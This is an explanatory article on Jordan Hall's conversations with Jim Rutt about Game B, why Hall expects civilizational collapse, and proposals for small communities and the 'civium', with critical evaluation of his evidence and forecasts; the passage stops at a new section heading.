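# Jordan Hall on The Jim Rutt Show: civilization, coordination and technology

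## Hall, Rutt and their conversations since 2019

Jordan Hall is a technology entrepreneur, investor and essayist who writes and speaks about how civilizations hold together and why they fail. Since August 2019 he has been a recurring guest on The Jim Rutt Show, a podcast that the retired technology executive Jim Rutt started that June and hosted until his death in May 2026. The two men were already longtime collaborators, having helped start Game B around 2012. Game B is an attempt to work out what could replace present civilization, which they called Game A, and much of what they discussed on the show grew out of it.

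Hall co-founded DivX, a digital-video company, and Neurohacker Collective, which sells nootropics (supplements meant to improve mental performance). He was also a trustee of the Santa Fe Institute, a research center for complexity science, according to *The Transcendent OODA Loop*, an episode of the podcast No Way Out. His biography on The Jim Rutt Show's website also mentions a few years at Harvard Law School and a long interest in artificial intelligence and in the philosophers Gilles Deleuze and Manuel DeLanda. On Neurohacker's website, he once summed up his outlook by saying that humanity is in a transition that will probably kill everyone, as in *Mad Max*, but might end in something like *Star Trek* if people learn to think and act together much better than they do now.

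Rutt had the longer business career. He founded or helped build several information companies before becoming chief executive of Network Solutions, which ran the .com, .net and .org domains, according to a biography from George Mason University's Krasnow Institute. He joined Network Solutions in 1999, negotiated its $15 billion sale to Verisign and left in 2001, according to Virginia Tech's *Jim Rutt*. He was a researcher at the Santa Fe Institute from 2002 to 2004, and he also served as its chairman. The writer Jonathan Rowson (2026) reported in *howdy on the other side* that Rutt died on 27 May 2026, aged 72.

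### How Game B began

Rutt described the group's origin at length in Denizen's *Game B with Jim Rutt and Jordan Hall*, an interview by the podcaster Jenny Stefanotti. His doubts began in about 1994, when he was chief technology officer of a multinational publishing company. Wealth was concentrating and social ties were weakening. He thought the system he worked in did not give most people a good life, but he had no remedy. Around 2008, after a trustees' meeting at the Santa Fe Institute, he and Hall talked for three or four hours and found they saw the problem in much the same way. In 2012 Rutt wrote 64 pages of loosely organized ideas, later known in the group as the "Rutt Doc", and sent them to Hall first.

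That September eight or nine people met in Staunton, Virginia, and decided to found a political party, though Rutt has admitted they knew nothing about political parties. They met again about every six weeks. By late 2012 they had 25 or 30 core members and had launched the Emancipation Party, with a platform that included a "citizenship wage" (in effect a universal basic income), a new monetary system, radical transparency and an end to the war on drugs. Years later Rutt still gave the ideas an A+, but he no longer believed that ten reforms enacted within the existing state and economy would be enough.

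Game B began as a side project in this plan. On the group's whiteboard, Hall drew the party and a ramp leading up to it, Game B, that would bring people in. Over the following meetings, the members decided that they had the order backwards, because if institutions of every kind were adapting too slowly to new technology and ecological limits, a party could fix only a small part of the problem. Interest in the party faded, and Game B became the main work.

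The group, which never had more than about a hundred people, then split into two factions. One believed Game B would come from making better people, and the other believed it would come from building better institutions. Rutt leaned toward institutions and later admitted he had been short-sighted about personal change. Hall was comfortable with institutions as an entrepreneur, and the thought of having to change himself scared him, but he suspected the personal-change faction had a point and was frustrated when the two sides could no longer work together. Rutt also blamed the split on the group's failure to discuss how it would govern itself, even though it meant to redesign civilization. Members had assumed that governance would somehow emerge, but it did not.

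In 2013 or 2014, Rutt saw no way to reconcile the factions and told everyone to go into "spore mode". He meant that members should scatter, take what they had learned with them, and perhaps start again elsewhere, like the spores of a fern or fungus, which can lie in the ground for decades until conditions suit them. Hall gave a gentler account in episode 26 of The Jim Rutt Show, in which the group saw that it could get no further and stopped.

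By August 2019, in The Jim Rutt Show's *Transcript of Episode 8*, neither man was defending a side in the choice between people and institutions. Rutt called the choice a false one and said he was now happy with both, and Hall replied that it was "absolutely both". Hall added that the personal work is less about improving people than about undoing the harm Game A has done them, above all through schooling. Rutt told Denizen that the two halves need each other because institutions are made of people, so more capable people can build better ones, and some institutions, such as schools, make people more capable. That is sensible, but it does not tell a small group how to divide its time and money, and factions fight over that kind of decision.

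Between 2013 and 2018 Hall developed the theory of Game B with Daniel Schmachtenberger and Forrest Landry, who had reached similar conclusions by other routes. The biologist Bret Weinstein, an early associate, spoke about Game B to a wider public, and around 2018 the term began to circulate on Twitter and Facebook. Rutt had opened a Facebook group in 2014 for the original members, who posted about once a month. Newcomers who searched for "Game B" found the group, and it soon had several thousand members.

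In November 2019 Hall was delighted with this revival because strangers were coordinating with nobody in charge, which was how Game B was supposed to look. He sounded less enthusiastic in the Denizen interview, where he said that he had essentially no connection with the online movement and that people skilled at marketing had, to some extent, turned the idea into pop music. Rutt kept investing in the Facebook group because it kept producing new leaders, and he said he wished Hall would follow it more. Rutt attributed the difference to temperament, saying that he would always lean toward practice and Hall toward theory.

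### The recorded conversations

Hall's main appearances on the show are these:

- *Jordan "Greenhall" Hall and Game B* (episode 8, 19 August 2019): the history of Game A, why it is ending, and a first sketch of Game B.
- *Jordan Hall on the Game B Emergence* (episode 26, 18 November 2019): what Game B is and how something so small might outgrow Game A.
- *On COVID-19 & Complexity* (a short extra, 25 March 2020): what the pandemic was teaching about how societies notice and respond to danger.
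- *The Religion That Is Not a Religion* (episode 170): a three-way conversation with the cognitive scientist John Vervaeke.
- *Cities, Civiums, and Becoming Christian* (episode 223): new forms of settlement, and Hall's conversion.
- *Is God Real?* (episode 255): a conversation on the question in the title.
- Episode 284: advanced AI, and whether states, markets or something else should direct it.
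- *Reality as Relationship and Why the Dead Are Still With Us* (episode 342, 5 May 2026): the groundwork of Hall's worldview, including his idea of the soul.

Episode 342 came out about three weeks before Rutt died. According to Life Itself's *In Memoriam Jim Rutt*, he had learned the previous autumn that he had brain cancer, and he kept recording the show and working on a book about Game B almost until his death. The show released four more episodes, none with Hall, the last on 2 June 2026.

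Hall and Rutt are friends who share most of their premises, and some of their talks are close to improvisation. Rutt usually spent about ten hours preparing for a guest, but for episode 8 he and Hall dropped the prepared topics at Hall's request. Hall wanted to practice thinking as opposed to what he calls "simulated thinking", the habit of meeting a new situation with stock responses. Before starting on his history of civilization, Hall warned listeners that most of it was probably rough at best and that a sizeable part was simply wrong. His dates, for example, are inconsistent. Early in the conversation he puts the beginnings of Game A near the start of agriculture, and Rutt takes up the story at Jericho, about 10,000 years ago. Later Hall says that humanity has been using the Game A toolkit for some 25,000 years, and neither man remarks on the discrepancy.

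Rutt does push back, but far more on feasibility than on history. In the same episode he asks whether faster technological progress might let the world avoid a collapse, and how "150 hippies" with better group methods would ever take control of the energy that eight billion people use. When Hall makes a claim about Rome or the Chinese dynasties, Rutt usually offers another example that fits.

The transcripts also contain errors. The Jim Rutt Show labels them as rough and says that neither man has revised them. In the episode 8 transcript, Hall names "detection" as a cause of Game A's failures where he plainly means "defection", and Rutt appears to say that people typically have *more* than 150 real friends while explaining that 150 is about the limit. Game A is "inexplicably" self-terminating in the episode 26 transcript but "inexorably" so in the Denizen interview. An idea that recurs in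 several conversations is therefore more reliable than a striking phrase that appears once.

### The working vocabulary

Hall builds much on the Dunbar number, one of a few terms that recur throughout. The anthropologist Robin Dunbar estimated that one person can keep track of about 150 others. Rutt illustrates this with hunter-gatherer bands, which, by his account of Dunbar's findings, nearly always split in two as they approached that size.

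Hall uses the prisoner's dilemma, a standard model in game theory, to explain why the number matters. Two players each choose whether to cooperate or defect. Each does better by defecting, whatever the other does, but both do better if both cooperate than if both defect. If they meet only once, defecting is the rational choice. If they meet repeatedly and remember each other's choices, they can do better by playing "tit for tat", which means cooperating at first and then copying the other player's last move. Hall told Denizen that in a group of up to 150, everyone is in effect playing the repeated game with everyone else. In a larger group, people no longer know and remember one another well enough, and they drift toward acting as if they will meet only once. Stefanotti put it more simply, saying that somebody in a small community will know who the thief is, but beyond a certain size the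 thief may get away with it. Hall makes the switch sound more automatic than it is. Repetition makes cooperation possible but does not guarantee it, since two players who always defect have no reason to change unless the other does.

Hall uses "defection" to mean gaining at the expense of a group whose cooperation one benefits from, which is broader than a move in a two-player game. A band member who eats with the others but leaves the hunting to them is defecting, and in Hall's view so is one who tries to make himself boss. He says bands are extraordinarily good at stopping both. Rutt supports the point about bosses by citing *Hierarchy in the Forest*, in which the anthropologist Christopher Boehm argues that small bands nearly everywhere refused to tolerate them. In Rutt's retelling, weapons made this possible because they allowed two weaker males to kill a dominant one.

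Game A is Hall's name for the arrangement that let groups grow far past 150 people. It must get a living from nature, hold its own against rival groups, and survive defection from within. Its basic device is the formal role, which lets millions of strangers do business with each other, as a server and a customer do at McDonald's. Hall counts feudalism, capitalism and classical slavery as variations on the same design. The term therefore covers nearly every large society in recorded history, which leaves few independent cases for testing claims about what Game A must do.

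Competition between such groups can produce a multipolar trap, in which each competitor does something that harms everyone because stopping alone would mean losing. In episode 26 of The Jim Rutt Show, Hall gives the example of AI researchers at Google. He says they know that they are in an arms race and that it makes them reckless, but they believe somebody else would pull ahead if they slowed down. Rutt called this a "game theoretical trap" and added a national version, in which developers cut corners on safety for fear that China will get there first. Such a race can happen even if nobody is cheating and every competitor sincerely wishes that all of them would slow down.

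Hall's other basic distinction, between the complicated and the complex, comes from the management theorist Dave Snowden. A Boeing 777 is complicated because a big enough database could list all its many parts and their relationships, and in principle, as Rutt puts it, one could take the aircraft apart and put it back together. A hummingbird is complex because nobody can dismantle and reassemble it, no finite list captures everything it might do, and a small change in it or its surroundings can have large, unpredictable effects. It is also sturdier in some ways, because animals heal and compensate for damage in ways that aircraft do not, although Rutt's claim that a hummingbird can often fly with a broken wing is doubtful. Hall sees a society built on formal roles as a complicated system for managing human beings, who are complex.

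From this he gets one of his short definitions of Game B, the capacity to navigate complexity without relying on complicated systems. He distrusts definitions here because concepts that developed inside Game A may distort what they describe, so he prefers to offer several and let the listener look for what they have in common. Another is "a meta-protocol for hyper-collaboration". For example, a woman in Toronto and a team in Bulgaria are working on a problem for their own reasons, without anyone having assigned it. Six weeks later Hall needs exactly what they have made, asks around, and is talking to them within a couple of conversations. The founding group had settled on three attributes: Game B would have no hierarchy, would be a network, and would stay stable over long periods. Hall says hunter-gatherer bands already lived without complicated systems, but only in groups of up to about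 150. By about 2013, he and Rutt had arrived at the problem of how to keep what those bands had while including eight billion people, and in episode 8 he said it was still the same problem.

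## Why Hall thinks the present civilization will collapse

Hall argues that any society too large for its members to know one another will eventually fail, because people find ways around its rules faster than anyone can repair the rules. He made this case most fully in episode 8 of The Jim Rutt Show, through a history of how humans came to live in ever larger groups.

### From bands to formal roles

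Hall says that people living about 75,000 years ago perfected a way of cooperating in small bands. They could adapt through new tools and habits instead of waiting for their bodies to evolve, so a band that moved into unfamiliar country could become the top predator there within two or three generations. When a band grew too big, it split and one part moved on. After some 30,000 years the easy places were full, and other people had replaced nature as the main threat to a band. Groups tried many responses until several, in different parts of the world, arrived at Game A.

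Hall thinks the first Game A societies destroyed or absorbed their neighbors. As evidence he cites a genetic finding that about 90% of male lines died out around the time farming began. Rutt adds that a society that has grown by farming cannot peacefully return to foraging, because farming feeds many more people on the same land.

In a band everyone keeps track of everyone else, and Hall believes that humans evolved the brains for this because bands that failed to control cheats collapsed. Formal roles make that knowledge unnecessary, but they also protect people who do a job badly. Someone else takes over if a band's best flint-knapper becomes less skilled, but a bad king keeps his position. Hall's example is Joffrey, the vicious boy king in *Game of Thrones*.

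In Hall's terms, the laws and police of a large society are complicated systems used to manage complex people. The rules cover a finite number of cases, and people keep inventing new cases. Nobody can halt a society to redesign it, so officials patch the rules. The patches leave gaps, and eventually some family or faction uses one to gain an advantage over those who follow the rules. Hall compares such groups to a fungus that, he says, survives on the International Space Station in crevices nobody can clean. More policing means more rules and so more gaps. He therefore expects a Game A society to collapse from either defection or the systems it uses against defection.

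Hall connects this decay with simulated thinking. He accepts habit as useful, since it lets a practiced driver hold a conversation at the wheel, but he contrasts it with the open attention of a hunter following tracks. The problem arises when people mistake habit for all of thinking. He believes that schools teach this mistake from about third or fourth grade, when children learn that quick, correct answers matter more than understanding. A courtier can do well for years on stock responses, but someone living close to nature who relies on them may not survive a winter. People get less practice at noticing something new as their society becomes safer and more settled.

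Rutt's example of simulated thinking was Hechinger, a chain of about 120 home-improvement stores. He said its managers watched Home Depot approach for 20 years but improved nothing, and the company went bankrupt soon after Home Depot arrived. He assumed that simulated thinking was the cause, but had no evidence from inside the company.

### Three causes of failure, plus one

Hall counts "three plus one" causes of failure, and defection is the first. The second, that upkeep takes more and more resources, comes from the anthropologist Joseph Tainter. In *The Collapse of Complex Societies* (1988), Tainter defined collapse as a rapid, significant loss of an established level of social and political complexity, taking no more than a few decades. He used "complexity" to mean things like ranks, specialized jobs and central control, which Hall would call "complicated".

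Tainter argued that societies add these things to solve problems, and that they try the cheapest solutions first. Later solutions cost more and achieve less. The marginal return (the extra benefit from one more unit of spending) therefore falls, even while the total benefit may still be growing. Tainter cited world food production, which rose 34% between 1951 and 1966. To get that increase, farmers had to raise their spending on tractors by 63%, on nitrate fertilizers by 146% and on pesticides by 300%.

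Tainter says falling returns weaken a society in two ways. The society uses up its reserves on everyday running costs, so it has nothing left for a bad drought or an invasion. Its provinces and taxpayers also begin to think they would gain more by breaking away than by staying. Hall illustrates the rising cost with oil. In nineteenth-century Pennsylvania, he says, a shovel and a bucket may have been enough to extract it, while the modern supply needs deepwater rigs, pipelines, tankers and armed forces to protect them. The specialists who run such a system may have spent 30 years learning it and cannot easily switch to another.

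Hall's third cause is rivals, who can steal a society's best technology more easily than they could invent it. The "plus one" is exponential technology, whose destructive power keeps compounding. The first three causes bring down one version of Game A at a time, but Hall thinks exponential technology could end Game A altogether.

Hall uses Rome to show how the first three reinforce one another. By the fourth century, generals were fighting to become emperor, and roads and aqueducts were becoming harder to maintain. A good bureaucracy can run heavy infrastructure, but Rome's was growing more corrupt as its burden increased. The Germanic peoples on the border, who still policed defection well, spent six generations watching and copying the best of Rome. Rutt added that tax farmers, who bought the right to collect taxes, taxed businesses in the wealthy eastern half of the empire so heavily that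 much of its commerce shrank severely.

Tainter's account of Rome supports much of this. Plunder paid for Rome's conquests, but Rome then had to garrison and govern the territory for centuries out of its yearly revenue. It had survived disastrous defeats by Hannibal in the third century BC, but the defeat at Hadrianople in AD 378 weakened it badly, even though the losses were smaller relative to the empire's size and wealth.

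Tainter comes close to contradicting Hall on rivals, though. He holds that collapse can happen only in a power vacuum, because otherwise a strong neighbor will move in and govern the territory. He argues that the eastern Roman Empire could not collapse as the western did because the Sassanian Empire of Persia would have expanded into it. The eastern empire, whose ruin Rutt described, outlasted the western by nearly a thousand years.

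Hall and Tainter disagree partly about what counts as a collapse. Hall treats the end of the Roman Republic and the fall of each Chinese dynasty as examples of his pattern, while Tainter does not include changes of regime. But if Hall's cases include every change of regime, they are weak evidence for the kind of collapse he fears, in which billions of people lose their food supply.

### Why this collapse would be worse

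Hall thinks earlier collapses did not stop Game A because people elsewhere preserved much of what the fallen society knew. Rutt thought western Europe did not get back to the Roman level until about 1750. Hall says the current version of Game A began in 1776, was rebuilt after the Second World War and peaked around 1977.

Both men saw signs of late-stage defection in business. Rutt recalled that when he started work in 1975, most people he dealt with turned down some profitable deals because they considered them unethical, an idea that seemed laughable by the time Hall entered business in about 1994. Rutt also said that finance took 41% of American corporate profits around 2007. Moments later he restated this as 41% of the whole economy, a much larger claim because profits are only a small part of an economy.

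Hall thinks the next collapse will be different mainly because the whole world now depends on one system. When Rome fell, he says, Han China and the Parthians were more or less fine. Both had disappeared by 476, when the last western emperor lost his throne, but Hall is right that the fall of Rome was a regional event. Killing was also harder then, because a Roman soldier could only kill people within reach of his sword, whereas Hall expects gene editing to let small groups do enormous damage.

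Rutt added ecological limits to this argument. Easter Island and Norse Greenland ran into local limits, but eight billion people may already have overshot what the whole planet can support. He also stressed how many layers of technology now depend on one another, including power supply, fiber-optic cables and chips with five billion transistors. A Roman farmer could keep farming after the empire fell, but much of what people do today would become impossible if several of those layers failed.

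Hall guessed that pre-industrial farming could now feed only about one billion people, partly because much good land is paved over and much groundwater is gone. The world's population was about a billion in 1800, so the figure is plausible if survivors lost fertilizer, machinery and modern seed all together. Hall did not explain why a collapse would be that extreme. He expected the other seven billion people to fight for what remained, with weapons improving as quickly as they did between 1938 and 1945.

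Tainter also wrote that the next collapse would be global, but he did not think it was close. In his view, modern states compete too intensely for any of them to drop out, and a failing state will get a bailout or a new ruler. He thought the major powers could withstand falling returns well into the future, though they would eventually need a more abundant source of energy.

Tainter was also less gloomy than Hall about what collapse does to ordinary people. He argued that it can be "a rational, economizing process", because peasants who grow their own food may lose little besides an expensive government. He thought it a clear disaster only for people who could not produce their own food. In an industrial country that is nearly everyone, so his reasoning gives Hall some support on this point.

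### Whether better technology could prevent it

Rutt asked Hall whether the world might innovate its way through the crisis without a collapse, as techno-utopians believe. He argued that the Second World War had shown how fast human capability can grow under pressure. Hall agreed that people already had, or would soon have, the technical means to manage the global ecosystem sustainably for everybody. But he did not think they could use those means, because their ability to work out together what is true was failing first.

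His example was climate change. He had noticed more and more people deciding that it was unreal, harmless or a deliberate fraud, including some who had believed the opposite five years earlier. He said he could not blame them, because they no longer had trustworthy ways of finding out. Hall sees this as another case of defection, because everyone benefits from being able to believe what others say, and advertisers and propagandists exploit that trust for their own gain. He traced the change to the early 1970s, when as a child he saw a lie in a television commercial, then saw Richard Nixon lie, and noticed that adults seemed to accept both.

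This is a serious objection to relying on invention alone, but it applies to some inventions more than others. A vaccine campaign needs a great deal of public trust, while a cheaper solar panel needs much less, since a buyer who thinks climate change is a hoax may still want a lower electricity bill. Tainter doubted technological rescue for a different reason. He thought research itself gives diminishing returns and can provide only a respite. But his data on research and medicine ended by the early 1980s, and he still thought new energy technology deserved the highest priority.

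In episode 26 of The Jim Rutt Show, three months later, Hall presented the breakdown of sense-making as one of three linked dangers. Another is sudden destruction, as more people gain the power to release an engineered disease or shut down an electricity grid. The third is slow damage to the natural systems that keep people alive. He argued that competition drives all three through the same kind of multipolar trap as the race to build AI. The damage to sense-making comes from using brain science and algorithms to steer people's choices, whether to sell a gadget or win an election. Rutt called this an autoimmune disease, because the tools people could use to understand the world were damaging their understanding of it.

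### Lessons from the pandemic

In The Jim Rutt Show's *Transcript of Extra*, from March 2020, Hall and Rutt discussed the failure of the collective response to COVID-19. Rutt said that intelligence reports had pointed to a possible pandemic as early as late December, and that the government should have spent about $10 million on testing then and perhaps $50 million in January, but did not. Hall blamed centralized decision-making, in which information travels up through layers of officials to a few people who cannot decide everything at once. He said such a system copes badly with events that move fast, have many interacting effects, or carry a small chance of an enormous loss.

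Hall wanted many small groups to have money and the authority to act on early signs. Rutt worked out a version with a billion dollars a year and 10,000 people. Ten of them might commit $100,000 to testing and tell the rest, who could then join in or decide that the ten were worrying about nothing. Spending would grow with the evidence, before any senior official had to decide. Hall insisted that participants must gain when they are right and lose when they are wrong, as investors do. He said international airline shares had begun falling in late December or early January.

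They also wanted a society with more internal compartments. Rutt thought that if Westchester County in New York had kept 60 days of supplies, it could have locked down as soon as its New Rochelle outbreak began and probably stopped the spread to the city. Hall liked that Italy, Spain and the Netherlands could each make a different choice, whereas the United States was making one large bet. He admitted that leaders at the top would still have to settle some conflicts. Some people wanted to shut everything down for four weeks, while others had models he considered reasonable in which the disease soon fizzled out, and giving 10,000 people a budget would not have helped a president decide which side to believe.

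Rutt then asked whether the whole country could have something like Apollo's mission control. Hall imagined a database of everybody's skills, and perhaps their psychological profiles, from which the right experts could quickly form 30 or so working groups. This may be a good idea, but it is a complicated system by Hall's own definition, and it looks a little like the social credit system he had ridiculed seven months before.

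### Testing the theory

Some of Hall's supporting evidence is weaker than he made it sound. In *'Dunbar's number' deconstructed*, Lindenfors, Wartel and Lind (2021) re-estimated human group size from primate brain data. One of their methods gave a 95% interval of 4 to 520 people and another gave 2 to 336, so they considered it futile to specify any single number. Hall's argument doesn't require the figure 150, only some size beyond which people lose track of one another. But without a specific figure, it is harder to say when a group has passed that size.

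The loss of male lines is real, but it does not show that Game A states slaughtered their neighbors. Zeng, Aw and Feldman (2018) dated the loss to about 5,000 to 7,000 years ago, thousands of years after farming began in the Fertile Crescent, and attributed it to competition between clans that traced descent through men. Guyon and colleagues (2024) showed with a model that such clans could produce the same genetic pattern without violence if some clans grew faster than others and split as they grew.

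Scholars have not settled on one cause of collapse either, according to *Toward a General Theory of Societal Collapse* (2018), which turns Tainter's idea into a model of energy flowing through a society. Tainter did not claim that every complex society must reach falling returns, and he thought a new source of energy could reverse them for a time.

The Cambridge researcher Luke Kemp makes the recent argument closest to Hall's. In *Goliath's Curse*, Kemp (2025) uses a database of more than 440 societal lifespans over 5,000 years and, like Hall, begins with egalitarian hunter-gatherers. His publisher's summary says that all "Goliaths", his name for societies built on domination, contain the causes of their own demise, and that a modern collapse would probably be worse than any before it. Tangermann, in *Rude Awakening*, quotes Kemp as saying that "self-termination is most likely", though nobody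 can put a date on it.

Kemp blames inequality more than Hall does. Shannon's *The history and future of societal collapse* (2025) excerpts a Guardian interview in which Kemp argues that rich, status-obsessed elites lead societies to collapse, and that ordinary people were often better off afterward. *The People's History of Collapse*, an essay on Kemp's book, adds that democratic participation makes societies more resilient. If that is right, some large societies are much safer than others, and reform could delay collapse for a long time. Both are less likely under Hall's theory, in which formal roles are themselves the weakness.

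Hall says that no Game A society will endure for long, but he does not say how long, so any society still standing can be counted as one that has yet to fall. Even if every society eventually fell, that would not prove that corruption or rising costs were responsible. Suppose each state had a 0.5% chance of ending every year, no matter how old or corrupt it was. Its chance of lasting *t* years would be 0.995^*t*, which is about one half after 138 years and less than 1% after 1,000, so nearly all states would eventually fall by chance alone.

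A better test is whether states become more likely to fall as they age, as they should if defection and upkeep build up over time. Scheffer and colleagues (2023), in *The vulnerability of aging states*, found that the risk rises over roughly the first 200 years and then levels off, and that some states last for millennia. Washington State University's *Aging societies more vulnerable to collapse* reports that the study covered 324 premodern states. In the same piece, the archaeologist Tim Kohler says that droughts and other disasters are often only triggers, whose effect depends on a society's internal condition.

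The first 200 years fit Hall's story quite well, especially his claim that Chinese dynasties began to decay after three or four generations, but the leveling off does not fit a spiral that keeps getting worse. According to the University of Exeter's announcement of the study, some past societies survived crises and lasted much longer, but only by reinventing themselves. Hall had said that redesigning a society while it is running essentially never happens.

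### The China forecast

Hall once gave a date for a collapse. In August 2019 he told The Jim Rutt Show that China might be the last gasp of Game A. He found it funny that the Chinese had chosen social credit, because he saw it as a perfect attempt to manage complexity by making everything as complicated as possible. He imagined increasingly sophisticated AI sorting people into far more categories than American society had. He said the attempt would collapse if his model was right, and he gave "them" about seven years.

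Hall doesn't make clear who "they" are. His next sentence compares the "Xia dynasty" with earlier Chinese dynasties, but the Xia belongs to ancient China, so he almost certainly said "Xi". He therefore probably meant Xi Jinping's regime, although he could have meant only the social credit system. The seven years ended in August 2026. The Communist Party still governs China in December 2026, so if he meant the regime, the forecast has failed, unless "about" allows another year or two.

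The claim also fails as a forecast about social credit, because the system Hall described did not exist. In *China's Social Credit System in 2021*, a study for the Mercator Institute for China Studies, Drinhausen and Brussee (2021) found a fragmented collection of records, blacklists and local experiments. It dealt largely with whether companies and individuals obeyed laws and paid their debts, and did not give every citizen a single national score. Some cities tried awarding points to residents, but there was no nationwide AI system managing people's choices whose survival or collapse could have tested Hall's model.

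## What should replace it, and whether it needs a religion

Hall and Rutt agreed that whatever replaces Game A will have to start small, inside a civilization that holds nearly all the world's money and weapons. In episode 26 of The Jim Rutt Show, Hall argued that a small Game B could still win because it would be better at inventing things.

### How a small Game B could win

Hall started from the "adjacent possible", the biologist Stuart Kauffman's term for the new things that lie one step beyond those that already exist. Each invention becomes a part that people can use in others, so the number of possible combinations grows slowly for a long time and then very fast. He thought there had been too little to combine in 1750, or even 1950, but that the world had since reached the fast stage, where a group only slightly better at finding good combinations would soon pull far ahead.

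He also thought Game A was bad at this kind of search. In his view, bosses and bonuses suit a factory but hinder creative work, because a reward points people toward an answer someone has already chosen. One of his own examples does not support this. He had cited the Manhattan Project in episode 8 of The Jim Rutt Show to show that inventors now win wars, but its scientists worked in a secret program under an army general.

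Hall made up some numbers to show how the small system could overtake the large one. Game A has 1,000,000 units of power and gains 100,000 per period. Game B has 10,000 and grows by 10% per period. B passes A in the 71st period, with about 8.7 million units against 8.1 million. After 100 periods, it is more than 12 times as large.

This result depends on A slowing down. Like B, A grows by 10% in the first period, but its gain stays at 100,000, so by period 70 it is growing at only 1.25%. If A kept growing at 10%, it would stay 100 times larger than B forever. Rutt put the argument more carefully, saying that B would eventually win if it had the higher growth rate. That is true, but it could take a long time. If A grew at 9% and B at 10%, B would need 505 periods to overtake A.

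Hall gave no reason to expect Game A to slow down, and he feared it because its technology was accelerating. He also believed that copying a technology is easier than inventing it, so Game A could adopt Game B's inventions and perhaps some of its methods. He insisted that Game B develop wisdom before power, since faster invention alone would only bring disaster sooner. That is sensible, but it puts Game B at a disadvantage in a race against a rival that accepts no such limit.

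### Starting with one settlement

In episode 8, Rutt asked how 150 hippies could gain control of the world's energy use. Hall answered that it would take 1,500 to 3,000 people, and that they should be more like "Vulcan Spartans". He said that theory pointed to two possible paths, but he described only one. The nearest he came to describing a second was a closing remark that Game B would out-invent Game A.

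Hall described a path in which the founders build one complete small town, perhaps in rural Virginia, with its own schools, farms and energy supply, which he compared to a Mars colony. The town would sell valuable products, as a village of Google employees might, and buy what it could not yet make. Outsiders could move in or copy it. Forty people from San Francisco might live there for a couple of years, absorb the culture, and go home with 40 of the residents to start another town. Rutt pointed out that Mennonites had also spread this way.

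Hall hoped for growth like that of early Christianity. Growth could be very slow, though, because the main limits would be how quickly newcomers could recover from the damage Game A had done to them and how many a town could absorb without losing what held it together. A town of 2,500 would have to double almost 22 times to include eight billion people, which would take more than a century even if it doubled every five years. The Hutterites, a Christian group who share property and split their colonies at roughly 150 people, have existed for nearly 500 years and number only in the tens of thousands. The plan also leaves Rutt's question about energy mostly unanswered, because everyone outside the towns would keep using as much energy as before.

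In episode 26, Rutt called such a first attempt a "proto-B". It would combine whatever methods people had found by then for tasks such as raising children, earning a living and settling disputes, while still relying on Game A for things like computer chips and hospitals. Hall expected one to emerge almost by surprise among people who had been changing their lives for years. He counted his own family as a very low-level proto-B.

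Hall wanted to distinguish a proto-B from every earlier intentional community (a group who choose to live together by shared ideals). He recalled a documentary about one in Central America that sold goods such as coconut furniture and handwoven clothes to pay for its imports, which left it vulnerable to any change in the market. He thought a proto-B should attract software developers, designers and scientists. If it made seven leading AI researchers three times as productive, he said, they would earn far more than furniture makers. He had no example of a community that had done this, though he thought some blockchain projects had come close.

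Rutt put more hope in conviviality, a word Hall associated with the social critic Ivan Illich. Hall used it to mean designing a culture, with its gatherings, rituals and tools, so that people live well together. Rutt meant something simpler, such as singing around a campfire, and suspected that many people would give up a BMW and a huge house for it. Hall cited research by their old Game B colleague Joe Edelman, who repeatedly asked people which activities had felt meaningful. By Hall's account, people found a potluck picnic more fulfilling than a fancy dinner or an expensive vacation.

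Rutt argued that if conviviality is central, a proto-B must be a face-to-face community in one place. Hall mostly agreed but suggested two exceptions. People who met in person every month or every few months could do the rest of their work online, as he and Rutt did after years of meetings. Settled communities in places such as California and southern France could also collaborate at a distance. Rutt had been about to make the second point himself, and he expected people to move between communities until they found one that suited them. The first exception is harder to reconcile with conviviality, because friends who meet four times a year can finish a project together but can't give each other everyday help such as childcare.

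Rutt also asked what a proto-B would do about free riders, predators and sociopaths. He said many new societies had failed at this, either by turning into dictatorships or by becoming so nonjudgmental that nobody took out the trash and everyone left. Hall compared the problem to a two-year-old's tantrum. A good parent stays calm, stops the child from hurting anyone, and acts for everyone's benefit, including the child's. After an injustice, Hall would first try to understand what had happened and repair the relationship, and only then correct any imbalance.

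But a parent can pick up a two-year-old and is clearly in charge. Adults disagree about who wronged whom and who has the authority to decide, and Hall did not say how a community would settle that. Rutt gave a more practical answer four years later, in episode 223. He imagined a community that banned smartphones for children under 16 and expelled anyone who deliberately broke the rule. He argued that parents can hardly refuse their daughter a phone when all her friends have one, but can easily refuse when none of them do.

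Rules like this raise the question of how much members must agree on. Hall wanted "coherence", by which he meant parts forming a whole that increases the autonomy of each part. Rutt said the word had made him think of a cult until Hall added the part about autonomy. Rutt proposed "coherent pluralism", in which communities agree on a few principles and otherwise experiment freely. Neither man knew how to make either idea work far beyond 150 people. Hall called this the "hard problem of Game B" and said nobody had even a vaguely good approach. He offered an image of soap bubbles holding together in a current, but was not sure it explained anything.

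### The civium

Hall returned to the problem of scale in The Jim Rutt Show's *EP 223 Jordan Hall on Cities, Civiums, and Becoming Christian* (2024). He began with research by Geoffrey West, Luis Bettencourt and colleagues, who found that a city's income and inventions rise roughly with its population to the power of 1.15. When the population doubles, each person therefore earns about 11% more. Crime and disease also rise faster than population. Hall thinks cities therefore keep outgrowing their institutions and having to invent new ones, as London did with its sewers and professional police.

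Hall guessed that the benefits of a big city come from contact between minds, which until recently worked well only in person. If online contact became good enough, people could have those benefits without the crowding. They would live in small, long-settled communities and collaborate online with anyone in the world. Hall called this arrangement a "civium". Rutt saw the small communities as a return to an older scale of life. He estimated that 70% of Americans still lived in communities of 50 to 500 people in 1870.

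Hall said he could not prove this guess. It is also hard to reconcile with his view that people work together better online once they have spent time together in person, which suggests that part of a city's advantage comes from meetings that online contact cannot replace. Rutt noted that video calls since 2020 had not replaced every kind of in-person collaboration. A civium also depends on good local communities, and nobody had yet shown how to build them.

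Both men had tried to start such communities and backed away. Hall had traveled with his wife and daughter to many possible sites and lived with several groups. He had decided at 20 to become a vegetarian and remained one for 20 years, but he came to see that most people cannot simply choose a value and live by it without a community whose habits make that easy. He also concluded that designing a culture takes too long. The Puritans needed about six generations to develop a way of life that worked, he said, and then copied it in each new town down to the blacksmith's tools. He decided to look for an existing culture that had declined and help revive it.

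### From a designed religion to Christianity

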